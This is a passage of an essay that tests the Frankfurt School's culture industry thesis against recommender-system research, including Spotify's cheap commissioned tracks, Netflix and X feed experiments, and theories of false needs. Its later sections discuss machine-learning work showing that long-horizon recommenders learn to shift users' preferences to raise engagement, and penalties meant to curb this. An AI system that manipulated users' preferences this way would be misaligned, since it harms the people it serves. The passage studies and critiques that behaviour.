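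In other words, Ann moved towards folk and Ben towards jazz. This will disappoint anyone who hopes that recommenders broaden people's tastes, but it is also the opposite of forming a mass audience. Adorno and Horkheimer expected companies to multiply superficial differences between consumers while their actual consumption stayed the same, but in this experiment it became more different. An admirer of the chapter could reply that the podcasts were all much alike, but the experiment gives no reason to think so.

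Later simulations add to the disagreement. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Md Sanzeed Anwar, Grant Schoenebeck and Paramveer Dhillon (2024) measured the variety of what each user consumed separately from the differences between users. Recommendations based on past behaviour mainly made users more similar and had little effect on each user's variety. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, shoppers bought a wider variety of goods, but under some recommenders their purchases also became more similar.

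The studies' findings differ partly because they make different comparisons. Holtz and colleagues compared personal recommendations with lists that many people shared, and almost any personal list will vary more than a shared one. Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders with an ideal system that knows everyone's exact taste. A system that has to guess from other people's behaviour will tend to make users look more alike than that ideal would. A recommender could therefore make audiences less uniform than radio did but still more uniform than their tastes would justify. Adorno and Horkheimer would want a third comparison, with the tastes people would have developed without the culture industry, and none of these studies includes it.

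The studies also leave open Adorno's original claim that the songs themselves are alike. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Joan Serrà and colleagues, 2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that transitions between notes had become more restricted and the range of instrumental sounds had narrowed. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (Matthias Mauch and colleagues, 2015) studied about 17,000 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010 and found no steady trend towards sameness, since variety fell to a low point in the 1980s and then recovered.

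Both studies mostly cover years before recommenders became important, so they can't show what recommenders did to music. They do show that measured similarity depends on which songs and features researchers choose. Two songs with the same chords can differ in rhythm, words and voice. Adorno never specified how similar songs had to be before their remaining differences stopped mattering. Without such a limit, a defender of the thesis can always find some level at which all songs are the same.

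Pseudo-individualisation therefore describes some practices well, such as changing the picture shown for a film, but it doesn't show that all mass culture is identical. Adorno and Horkheimer's circle of retroactive need doesn't depend on that claim. A company could create a taste for folk in Ann and a taste for jazz in Ben, then cite both as evidence that it gives people what they want. In the 1940s a station could broadcast only one programme at a time, so manufactured demand tended to be uniform. If demand can be manufactured without being uniform, critics can no longer infer manipulation from the sameness of the products. They have to look for changes in listeners' tastes, which requires experiments.

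### When the platform also orders the music

A recommender usually ranks things that other people have made. It can change what users want, but it can't commission new songs to match. A company that commissions or generates songs as well as recommending them can adjust both supply and demand, like the publisher Adorno described.

Generating music is not enough to create such a circle. Berry describes people who use algorithms to produce endless variations of ambient music, then collect payments from services such as Spotify by having fake listeners stream the tracks. By one estimate, artificial listening made up as much as 10% of all streams in 2021. The plays look like demand, but nobody has come to like the music, and perhaps nobody has heard it. The producers are also outsiders taking money from the platform, whereas the culture industry thesis concerns suppliers who shape what the public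 wants.

Spotify's supply of background music is closer to the 1944 account. Liz Pelly's Harper's Magazine article *The Ghosts in the Machine* (2025) reports on an internal programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies provided tracks on terms cheaper for Spotify, and Spotify staff worked to get those tracks onto its playlists. By 2023, more than 150 playlists, with titles such as "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of this music. Spotify denied earlier accusations that it had created fake artists and put them on playlists.

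Cheaper music can change which songs a service profits most from recommending. In an invented example, each play is worth 0.5 cents to a service because it helps to keep the listener subscribed. An outside song costs the service 0.4 cents per play and a commissioned one costs 0.2. The listener plays 80% of the outside songs the service recommends and 60% of the commissioned ones. A system rewarded for plays would recommend outside songs, but one rewarded for profit would recommend commissioned songs because they earn 0.18 cents per recommendation, compared with 0.08 for outside songs.

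Now suppose that repeated exposure would raise her rate for commissioned songs to 80%. Each recommendation of one would then earn 0.24 cents, so a long-horizon learner would have an incentive to shift her taste toward them. If a system is rewarded only for engagement, its reward doesn't depend on who made a song. Once the company profits more from songs it commissioned, the learner's incentive resembles that of a publisher who plugs the songs he owns.

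Pelly's reporting does not show that Spotify built such a learner or that listeners came to want this music. Editors filled many of the playlists, and some told her that managers had pressed them to use the cheaper tracks. People at the company seem to have reasoned that listeners who put on music while they study or cook wouldn't notice the difference. Such indifference lets a company replace one song with another, but it is much weaker than the attachment Adorno thought plugging could create.

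The way musicians made the tracks is more revealing. Adorno and Horkheimer attributed narrow supply largely to risk. These recordings were cheap, and a musician told Pelly that he could record about fifteen in an hour or two, so an unusual one would have cost little. Yet the company that hired him sent him existing playlists as models and usually asked him to play more simply. To get onto the playlists, new recordings had to sound like the background jazz already there.

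## What experiments show about recommendations and taste

Unlike play counts, an experiment could show whether Spotify's listeners came to want the cheap background jazz on its playlists. Researchers would randomly pick some listeners to hear more of this music than the rest, then later compare what the two groups wanted. Random selection makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a clear difference at the end must come from what they heard.

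Platforms run experiments of this kind all the time, sometimes with a million people in each group, but they seldom measure what people want.

### Exposure, choice and taste

A recommender can change a listener's exposure (which songs reach her), her choices (which of them she plays) and her taste (which songs she would pick from a given menu). A change in one needn't lead to a change in the next. If the service promotes jazz, she may skip all of it, or she may play it because it is at the top of the screen and return to folk as soon as the promotion ends. Her taste has changed only if, after the promotion ends, she still picks jazz from a menu on which she used to pick folk.

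Most platform experiments record what users choose. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, tested a recommender that favours videos users are likely to be curious about. On a large Asian streaming platform, it increased clicks, video views and time spent, and the company adopted it. As with the live tests at Kuaishou and Pinterest, the results can't show whether users developed new tastes or the recommender predicted their existing tastes better.

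Researchers can infer people's preferences from their choices or ask them how much they like something. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that people don't always choose rationally and that their answers can depend on how the question is worded.

Only a want that persists after the influence stops is direct evidence that companies manufacture demand. If people stop choosing a song when its promotion ends, that is evidence that they pick what they see first. Adorno thought that listeners soon tired of each hit but kept wanting the same type of song, so a fair test of his claim would use new songs of that type.

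### Songs that looked popular

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, an experimental website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same songs compete eight times.

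Different songs won in different worlds, so success did not depend only on the songs themselves. The hits were also bigger than among participants who saw no download counts. Both effects grew when the site also listed the songs in order of downloads. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among participants who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly.

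These results support the part of Adorno's account in which announcers make a song a hit by calling it one, but they don't show that the counts changed anyone's taste. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The counts changed downloads by changing which songs people heard.

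For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which had 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let a song ranking form and then inverted it for some newcomers, so that the most downloaded song seemed to be the least downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall when the ranking was false. Adorno had claimed that any song could succeed if it met the minimum requirements and enough companies backed it. The experiment supports his claim for many songs, but it also suggests that a publisher who promoted the wrong ones would lose sales.

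For *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments on how recommendations affect the ratings people give after trying something. In two of them, participants saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, watched a television programme and immediately rated it. Their ratings moved towards the displayed rating, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The researchers found that the effect was linear, so doubling the distortion in the displayed rating roughly doubled the shift.

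Anchoring can make a recommender seem more accurate than it is. If a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but a prediction of 5 pulls her rating up to 3.6, the recorded error is 1.4 stars instead of 2. The recommender is then updated as if 3.6 were her own opinion. But because participants rated programmes straight after watching, the experiments don't show whether a high prediction made anyone keener to watch the programme again a month later. Some participants may have given a higher rating without liking the programme any more.

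### What Netflix's recommendations add

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on Netflix, with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations for one category of title, such as films or programmes in a particular language, and fewer for a random selection of other titles.

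The researchers used the experiment to check a statistical model, which they estimated from five weeks of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal to a user is the sum of her interest in it, inferred from what she has watched before, and a bonus if Netflix recommends it. When the experiment made some titles less visible, the model predicted fairly well what people would watch instead, with a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual shifts.

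Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to compare the probability that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to her with the probability that an average user watches the same title without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to selection, 6.8% to exposure and 41.9% to targeting.

An invented film with similar proportions illustrates these terms. Without a recommendation, 1 in 1,000 average users would watch it on a given day. With one, 3 in 1,000 would, so exposure adds 2. Among the users Netflix picks for this film, 16 in 1,000 would watch it without a recommendation, which is 15 more than average because of selection. With the recommendation, 30 in 1,000 of them would watch it, an increase of 14. Exposure accounts for 2 of those 14, and targeting, the stronger response of well-chosen users, accounts for the other 12.

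Most of the effect seems to come from finding people who are already interested, a result that film companies in the 1940s would have welcomed. But "without a recommendation" here means only without today's recommendation. If three years of earlier recommendations had given a user a taste for dating shows, the model would count that taste under selection, as an interest she already had. The result would then look like evidence that Netflix only serves existing wants, even though its recommendations had created this one.

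The model allows a user's preferences to change with everything she watches, but Zielnicki and colleagues say they were less interested in why one choice predicts the next. Watching a dating show may make her want another, or both choices may come from a taste she already had.

They also calculate how much engagement Netflix would lose with simpler recommendations: 4% with the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and 16% if it recommended titles at random. These are the model's predictions, not experimental results. The figures measure how much recommendations matter to the company, and they could matter a great deal even if no user's taste had ever changed.

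### A bedtime reminder that retrained the feed

One field experiment did follow people after the influence had supposedly ended. It ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where users see about 400 videos a day and watch around 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

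*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. The campaign backfired, and during that week the first group, which had the bonus, used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, while the increase in total use was about 0.8% to 1% for six weeks and then faded.

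People kept behaving differently after the bonus ended, but this does not necessarily mean their tastes had changed. The recommender was still using what it had learned during the campaign, which the researchers think was that some users liked celebrity videos more than it had estimated.

To check this explanation, the researchers treated the number of videos watched in each category as the number recommended multiplied by the share of those that users watched. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games had a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the other group, and books had a 2.4% smaller share. Categories that celebrity fans had tended to watch before the campaign gained the most.

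Users also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, but this increase was not clearly connected to celebrities. If the clips had worked like advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been largest for celebrity videos and similar categories.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the system recommended 2.1% more celebrity videos, and users watched 3.3% more of them. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the increase in viewing came from more recommendations, and one third from users watching a larger share of what they saw. The researchers think users watched a larger share because the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. That is plausible, but the users may also have changed slightly. For instance, a week of staying up late could have become a habit, which would help explain why night use rose so much more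 than total use.

The researchers also offer a weaker piece of evidence. They expected the feed to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

The platform could have tested the explanation more directly by freezing the recommender for half of the users with the bonus, so that it learned nothing from the campaign. The change would have been in the users if they had kept watching more at night, and in the feed if they had returned to their old behaviour.

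### Twenty years of book ratings

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used public data to examine whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their preferences, as one would expect if companies profit from predictable customers. The data contained about 51 million book ratings from some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018.

He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury had proposed in 2019. A reader's score for a category in a given period is the sum of her star ratings, each weighted from 0 to 1 by how well the book fits the category. Her normal range is within two standard deviations of her recent average score. If her score goes from above this range to below it, she counts as having changed her preference, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

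For example, a reader's scores for thrillers might be 20, 12, 10, 8 and 1, with only the first and last outside her normal range. The barrier is then 12 + 10 + 8, or 30. If she had gone on rating thrillers for two more periods, with a score of 8 each time, the barrier would have been 46.

Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the whole period, after accounting for how many books people rated. He acknowledges that this is no "smoking gun". He could see ratings but not recommendations, and Amazon's system probably learns more from browsing and purchases than from ratings. He could also calculate the barrier for only about 50,000 users, those who had rated enough books and whose preferences had changed enough.

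This last restriction is a serious problem because it excludes the most successful manipulation. If recommendations had made a reader so fond of thrillers that she never gave them up, her score would never fall below the range, and she would be missing from the data. There is also no comparison with a bookseller that made no recommendations. Amazon's customers, its catalogue and people's reasons for rating books all changed in those twenty years, and any of these changes could have slowed the decline in readers' scores.

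### Political opinions on Facebook, YouTube and X

Experiments on politics come closer to measuring lasting change, because researchers can survey people about their opinions outside the feed. Opinions about gun control differ from tastes in music, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's account of user tampering covers both.

For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they report that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. In a related experiment,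 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effects on attitudes.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tested the opposite change, making recommendations more one-sided. The experiments used a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on three of the experiments, describes the procedure. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched or skipped a first video, then chose the next from four recommendations, continuing for up to five videos. For some participants, most recommendations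 took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides.

The one-sided recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions. The later article reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, and Liu and colleagues describe the effects as limited. The sessions were short: participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the final questions, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers caution that their design does not measure the effects of years of viewing or the effects on unusually susceptible people.

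An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through a polling company and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

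The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their old feed. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
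| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from the last row, all the effects of switching on are statistically significant. None of the effects of switching off are.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and showed posts from news organisations 58% less often. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so part of its earlier influence probably remained in their feeds.

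This is better evidence of lasting influence than a rise in clicks, but the researchers didn't follow the same people through both changes. Those who switched the algorithm on had earlier chosen not to use it, and may have differed from the others in ways the surveys didn't record. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Someone with the opposing view could say the feed persuaded people who already leaned that way.

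Even the continued following is ambiguous, because a person may still want to read an activist's posts or may never have bothered to unfollow him. Either way, she still gets his posts, so the experiment can't show what she would think if his influence stopped.

### Two readings of a null result

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and half of the experiment on X, found no clear change in opinions. Yet the Facebook experiment changed the feed enough to make people spend much less time there, and the YouTube experiments changed what people watched. The simplest explanation, and probably the right one, is that feeds have little influence on what people think. Adorno's interviewees, who enjoyed a royal wedding without taking it seriously, would fit this explanation too.

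The other explanation is that the experiments were too short and the control groups had already used these systems for years. Suppose a feed eventually shifts people's opinions by 10 points, moving them half of the remaining distance each year. Seven weeks would shift a newcomer by only about 0.9 points. If the effect wore off at the same rate, a long-time user who gave up the feed for seven weeks would also move back by about 0.9 points, leaving her about 9 points from where she started. Because the feed had already changed both groups, the experiment would miss most of its influence.

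The experiment's short length alone can't explain the results on X, because it would make the effects of switching the algorithm on and off look equally weak. Something must also have preserved the algorithm's influence after people switched it off, and the accounts they followed are a good candidate. People on Facebook also kept their friends and the pages they followed, so Gauthier and colleagues think the same mechanism may explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect.

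For YouTube, the main uncertainty is whether small effects add up. If each session shifted a viewer's opinion by 0.01 standard deviations and the shifts lasted, a hundred sessions would shift it by one standard deviation. If half of the accumulated shift faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment with a single session can't distinguish these cases, and few experiments are large enough to detect an effect of 0.01. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect, which gives about 1,100 people for an effect of 0.12 but 160,000 for 0.01.

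If critics of recommenders cite participants' earlier exposure every time an experiment finds no effect, no result could count against them. They need to say which people should show an effect, and the obvious choice is people who have never used the system.

### An experiment that could separate them

A music service that is about to open in a new country could run a suitable experiment with consenting newcomers and with established users elsewhere. It might go as follows:

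1. Before anyone uses the new service, all participants listen to short extracts from unreleased songs in several genres, without titles or popularity figures. They choose a few songs to keep, which gives them a reason to choose honestly.
2. For a year, the service assigns participants at random to one of three feeds. The first is its ordinary recommender, the second picks songs at random, and the third is the ordinary recommender with extra songs from one genre, which the researchers draw by lot for each person.
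3. The service then deletes everyone's profile, playlists and followed artists, and gives all participants the same unpersonalised selection for three months.
4. Participants repeat the first test with new songs, once at the end of the year and again after the three months.

The third feed assigns genres by lottery because an ordinary recommender shows folk songs to people it predicts will like them. If participants who drew folk choose more folk songs at the end than those who drew jazz, the system's skill at guessing tastes can't be the reason. Deleting the profiles prevents the recommender from carrying the effect forward, as it did after the bedtime reminders. Using new songs tests for a taste for the genre instead of familiarity with particular tunes.

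If the feeds changed what newcomers played for a year but not their choices in the tests, recommendations would have little influence on taste. If newcomers' choices changed and the change lasted through the three months, while established users on the random feed chose much as before, the earlier null results would probably reflect tastes that had already formed. If newcomers' choices changed at first but then reverted, the service would have created wants that faded without its constant support.

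A lasting preference for folk could still mean that people had discovered an existing taste. To check, the researchers could play a few well-chosen folk songs to participants who had drawn other genres. As with the listener in Della Lena and colleagues' model, only a quick change of mind about folk would clearly point to an undiscovered taste.

With 20,000 newcomers on each feed, the experiment could detect differences of about 0.03 standard deviations between feeds. Comparisons between genres would be less precise, because each genre would have only a fraction of those listeners. The main obstacle is that only the company can delete profiles and control every recommendation, and it would have to pay for a study of whether its product changes its customers. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help only because X let users choose between the two feeds.

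## Which preferences count: false needs and the search for a baseline

Suppose the year-long experiment with newcomers found a lasting change in taste. The researchers would know that recommendations had changed what people want, but not whether anybody was worse off. Imagine two participants. Nina joined the service as a pop fan, and her feed gradually led her to jazz. Paul joined as a jazz fan, and his feed just as gradually led him to pop. Both enjoy what they now hear and listen more than they used to.

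Many people would congratulate Nina and feel slightly sorry for Paul, probably because they think jazz is better music. Adorno would have disagreed, since he thought swing was as standardised as any other hit music. Either way, this is a judgement about music, not about what the service did to either listener. Anyone who objects to the influence itself needs a baseline, meaning the preferences Nina or Paul would have had without it, and a reason to give those preferences more weight than their present ones. The fact that the service influenced them isn't enough, because, as Hayek argued, people learn most of their wants from others.

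### Marcuse's false needs

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher who had worked at the Institute for Social Research in the 1930s, gave critical theory's best-known answer. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) accepts that society has always shaped people's needs beyond the biological level. He calls a need false if particular social interests impose it on people to keep them down, and says such needs perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". Satisfying a false need may make someone happy, but he calls this "euphoria in unhappiness". He considers most of the usual needs to relax, have fun and follow advertisements false, and argues that only the vital needs for food, clothing and housing have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

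This definition combines where a need comes from with what it does, but a need can meet one condition without meeting the other. A factory owner might pay for evening classes because he wants workers who can read the instructions on his machines. The workers come to love reading, and some of them read about trade unions. The owner's interest created this need, but the need doesn't keep them down.

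Marcuse judges needs by how far they allow everyone to develop, given the available resources. He thinks meeting everyone's vital needs and reducing toil and poverty are valid aims everywhere. These standards make it easy to fault a country that builds luxury cars while people go hungry, but they are much less help with Nina and Paul. If both listen in the evening to recover for another day of dull work, Marcuse would probably call both tastes false.

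Marcuse leaves the final decision about which needs are true or false to individuals themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". Until then, he says, their answers are not really their own, but no tribunal may decide for them either. He says this makes it unavoidable to ask how people who have been dominated so effectively could create the conditions of freedom by themselves.

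It is hard to see how Marcuse can know that most prevailing needs are false if nobody is yet entitled to decide which ones are. He could reply that he is offering readers an argument to consider, not a ruling. That is reasonable, but his theory gives him grounds to discount any reader who disagrees.

Marcuse also considers the objection that he overrates the media and people would have the same needs without them. He replies that the conditioning began long before radio and television. If so, switching off the radio, or a recommender, would not reveal what people really want. The reply also weakens the complaint against any one company, because Paul's attachment to jazz had a history too, and the service may only have replaced one conditioned taste with another. Marcuse accepts that even liberation replaces one system of conditioning with another, and hopes the new one will consist of true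 needs.

### Hunger, Hedy Lamarr and the bread ration

More than twenty years earlier, Adorno had refused to sort needs in this way. In the summer of 1942, exiled members of the Institute held a seminar on needs in Los Angeles. According to New Left Review's *introduction to ‘theory of needs’*, the economist Friedrich Pollock led a preliminary discussion and Adorno contributed a short text. Kuppe, writing in the German weekly Jungle World, says the demand that everyone should be able to drink a glass of milk every day prompted a debate about whether capitalism could raise everyone's standard of living.

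In *Theses on Need* (1942), Adorno argues that nobody can separate the natural part of a need from the social part. His example is hunger. Locusts would satisfy hunger if it were purely a bodily need, but most Europeans are hungry for food that doesn't disgust them, and what disgusts them depends on their history. So even hunger can't provide a baseline free of social influence.

Adorno concludes that theorists can't decide in advance which needs are authentic and which are fabricated. They can't accept them all either, because a class society has produced them. He also rejects the distinction between deep and superficial needs. A Beethoven symphony under Toscanini, he writes, is no better than an entertainment film, since monopoly has taken over both. On this view, Nina can't claim that her taste has improved just because jazz has more prestige than pop.

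Adorno looks instead for self-defeating needs, such as the wish to escape monotonous work through entertainment that is just as monotonous. A critic can identify these by comparing what people were looking for with what they got, without knowing what they would have wanted in a different society. Paul has a reason to complain if he wanted a break from routine and his pop playlists soon feel like another routine, but if they refresh him, this argument gives nobody a reason to complain on his behalf.

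Adorno also predicts that if production served people's needs directly, including the needs that capitalism had created, those needs would change. He mocks committees that classify needs and hand out part of the bread ration in the form of Gershwin records. He proposes instead to satisfy people first and see what they still want.

This is a sensible order, but Adorno is already sure of the result. He calls it absurd to think that a revolutionary society would want the bad acting of Hedy Lamarr or Campbell's bad soups. He adds that even testing this would require a radical change in society. Because his theory can't sort needs in advance, it gives him no grounds for ruling these out.

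### Content, function and origin

Raymond Geuss, a philosopher who examined the Frankfurt School's arguments in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguishes three kinds of defect that critics find in a set of beliefs and attitudes. They may object to its content, its function or its origin. The same distinction can be applied to Paul's new taste:

- Content: Paul likes certain songs partly because he thinks all his friends play them, and the service has shown him false figures.
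- Function: his taste helps to maintain an arrangement that harms people, for example one that leaves musicians unable to make a living.
- Origin: the service made jazz hard to find because it cost more per play, and Paul took up pop without knowing this.

Judging beliefs and tastes by their function or origin requires care, because a belief can be true even if it suits the powerful, and a person can acquire a good taste from someone with bad motives. Paul might have discovered pop through a greedy company and still be glad he did.

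Geuss gives the person concerned a large part in deciding which preferences count. In a passage quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), he writes that critical theories aim to make people aware of "hidden coercion", which frees them to determine where their true interests lie. This suggests that a researcher could tell Paul how he came to like pop and see whether he still wants it. If he loses interest once he learns why jazz disappeared from his feed, the objection to the change in his taste is his own and not a critic's.

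The consumers in the last sentence of the culture industry chapter would pass this test, because they see through the products and still buy them. Either their wants are not defective or, as Adorno and Horkheimer clearly thought, knowing the truth is not enough to free them. Geuss therefore discusses a more demanding idea, that people's real interests are the ones they would form with perfect knowledge or under conditions that left them free to choose. Machine-learning researchers have proposed a very similar idea.

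### Natural shifts and safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still seem to perform well, as long as she stayed engaged. They choose some preference shifts they consider fairly safe and treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate, without trying to define a good shift.

One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, because people also change their minds without a recommender. They would rather know how a user's preferences would develop if she were "omniscient" and had full agency over the process, able to reach all content directly and to process it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they settle for random recommendations as an approximation and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

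To measure a departure from either baseline, they take the items that the user chose under the actual recommender. They compare each item's value to her present preferences with its value to the baseline preferences:

distance = sum over all steps of the expected value of (xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀsₜ)

Here xₜ is the item she chose at step t, uₜ her preferences at that time, and sₜ the baseline preferences. The distance is large if she now values her choices much more than she would have under the baseline preferences.

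Suppose two numbers describe how much a listener likes pop and jazz. Nina began at (0.8, 0.2) and is now at (0.2, 0.8). A jazz song, (0, 1), is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.2 at the start, so playing it adds 0.6 to the distance. Paul moved the opposite way, from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), so each pop song he plays also adds 0.6. The two changes are equally suspicious when measured from the listeners' initial preferences.

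Using random recommendations as the baseline can separate Nina from Paul, but for a bad reason. The simulated users in this work tend to adopt preferences they expect future recommendations to satisfy. Suppose 90% of the service's catalogue is pop. With random recommendations, Paul might have drifted to (0.6, 0.4) and Nina to (0.85, 0.15). A pop song then adds only 0.2 to Paul's distance, while a jazz song adds 0.65 to Nina's. By this measure, the service's role in leading Paul to pop looks almost harmless, while Nina's jazz looks alarming.

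Random selection removes the recommender's influence but keeps the influence of whoever filled the catalogue, which is what Adorno and Horkheimer criticized. If a film studio made only standardized films and showed them in random order, its audience's growing taste for them would count as natural under this baseline.

### What the penalty costs

Carroll and colleagues tested their measures in a simulation that represents each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees, which makes them easier to satisfy, so a recommender can gain by shifting their preferences there.

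The researchers trained some recommenders only to increase engagement. They trained others to increase the sum of three equally weighted values: the value of the chosen items according to the user's present, initial and natural preferences. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Present preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Combined score |
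|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 but cut the combined score from 9.69 to 6.33. It moved users into one small region of the circle, where they chose items that had almost no value under their initial preferences and negative value under their natural ones. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Users drifted the opposite way under random recommendations.

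The penalised long-horizon system has by far the highest combined score, at 16.05. Because it was trained to increase that score, the result shows that the training worked, but not that the users were better off. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would not. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the ordinary myopic system's.

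A company would also have to estimate preferences that it can't observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of the users on past recommendations and choices, and used it both to train and to evaluate new recommenders. For the unpenalised long-horizon system trained this way, the model's estimate of the combined score was more than twice the true figure. The estimate for the penalised system was still much higher, so such a model may help a company compare two recommenders, but it is less useful for judging whether either is safe.

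All these scores have a further problem, because the simulation uses the same number for a user's engagement with an item and for the item's value to her. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that recommender research as a whole lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers commonly justify recommenders by saying that they estimate what people prefer and then supply it, as if satisfying a preference made someone better off. According to Khosrowi and Beck, most researchers never explain which preferences matter for welfare, and rely on economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted.

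If this is right, combining three sets of preferences doesn't solve the problem, because any of the three might be a poor guide to what is good for the user. A baseline can show that preferences have changed, but calling the change a loss still requires explaining why the baseline preferences deserved to be satisfied.

### Eight ways to choose among a person's preferences

Carroll and Dragan, with Stuart Russell and others, address this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has several possible states of mind, and each has its own reward function, which is a rule for valuing what the system does. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another. If no way of acting is best according to every reward function, the situation is normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

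Their main example is Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob now values exposure at −100. The first exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then value each further exposure at 100. Over three steps, a system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than it would get by leaving him alone. It therefore exposes him, even though he doesn't now want to become a conspiracy theorist.

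Bob's figures could also describe a man who dreads his first piano lessons and later loves playing. Carroll and his co-authors make this point with another story that fits the figures, in which the influence seems desirable. A rule based only on the numbers cannot be used to approve of one case and condemn the other. The same is true of Nina and Paul, whose figures differ only in the names of the genres.

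The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should satisfy:

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Permits any influence that she later approves of |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can stop her from changing her mind |
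| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
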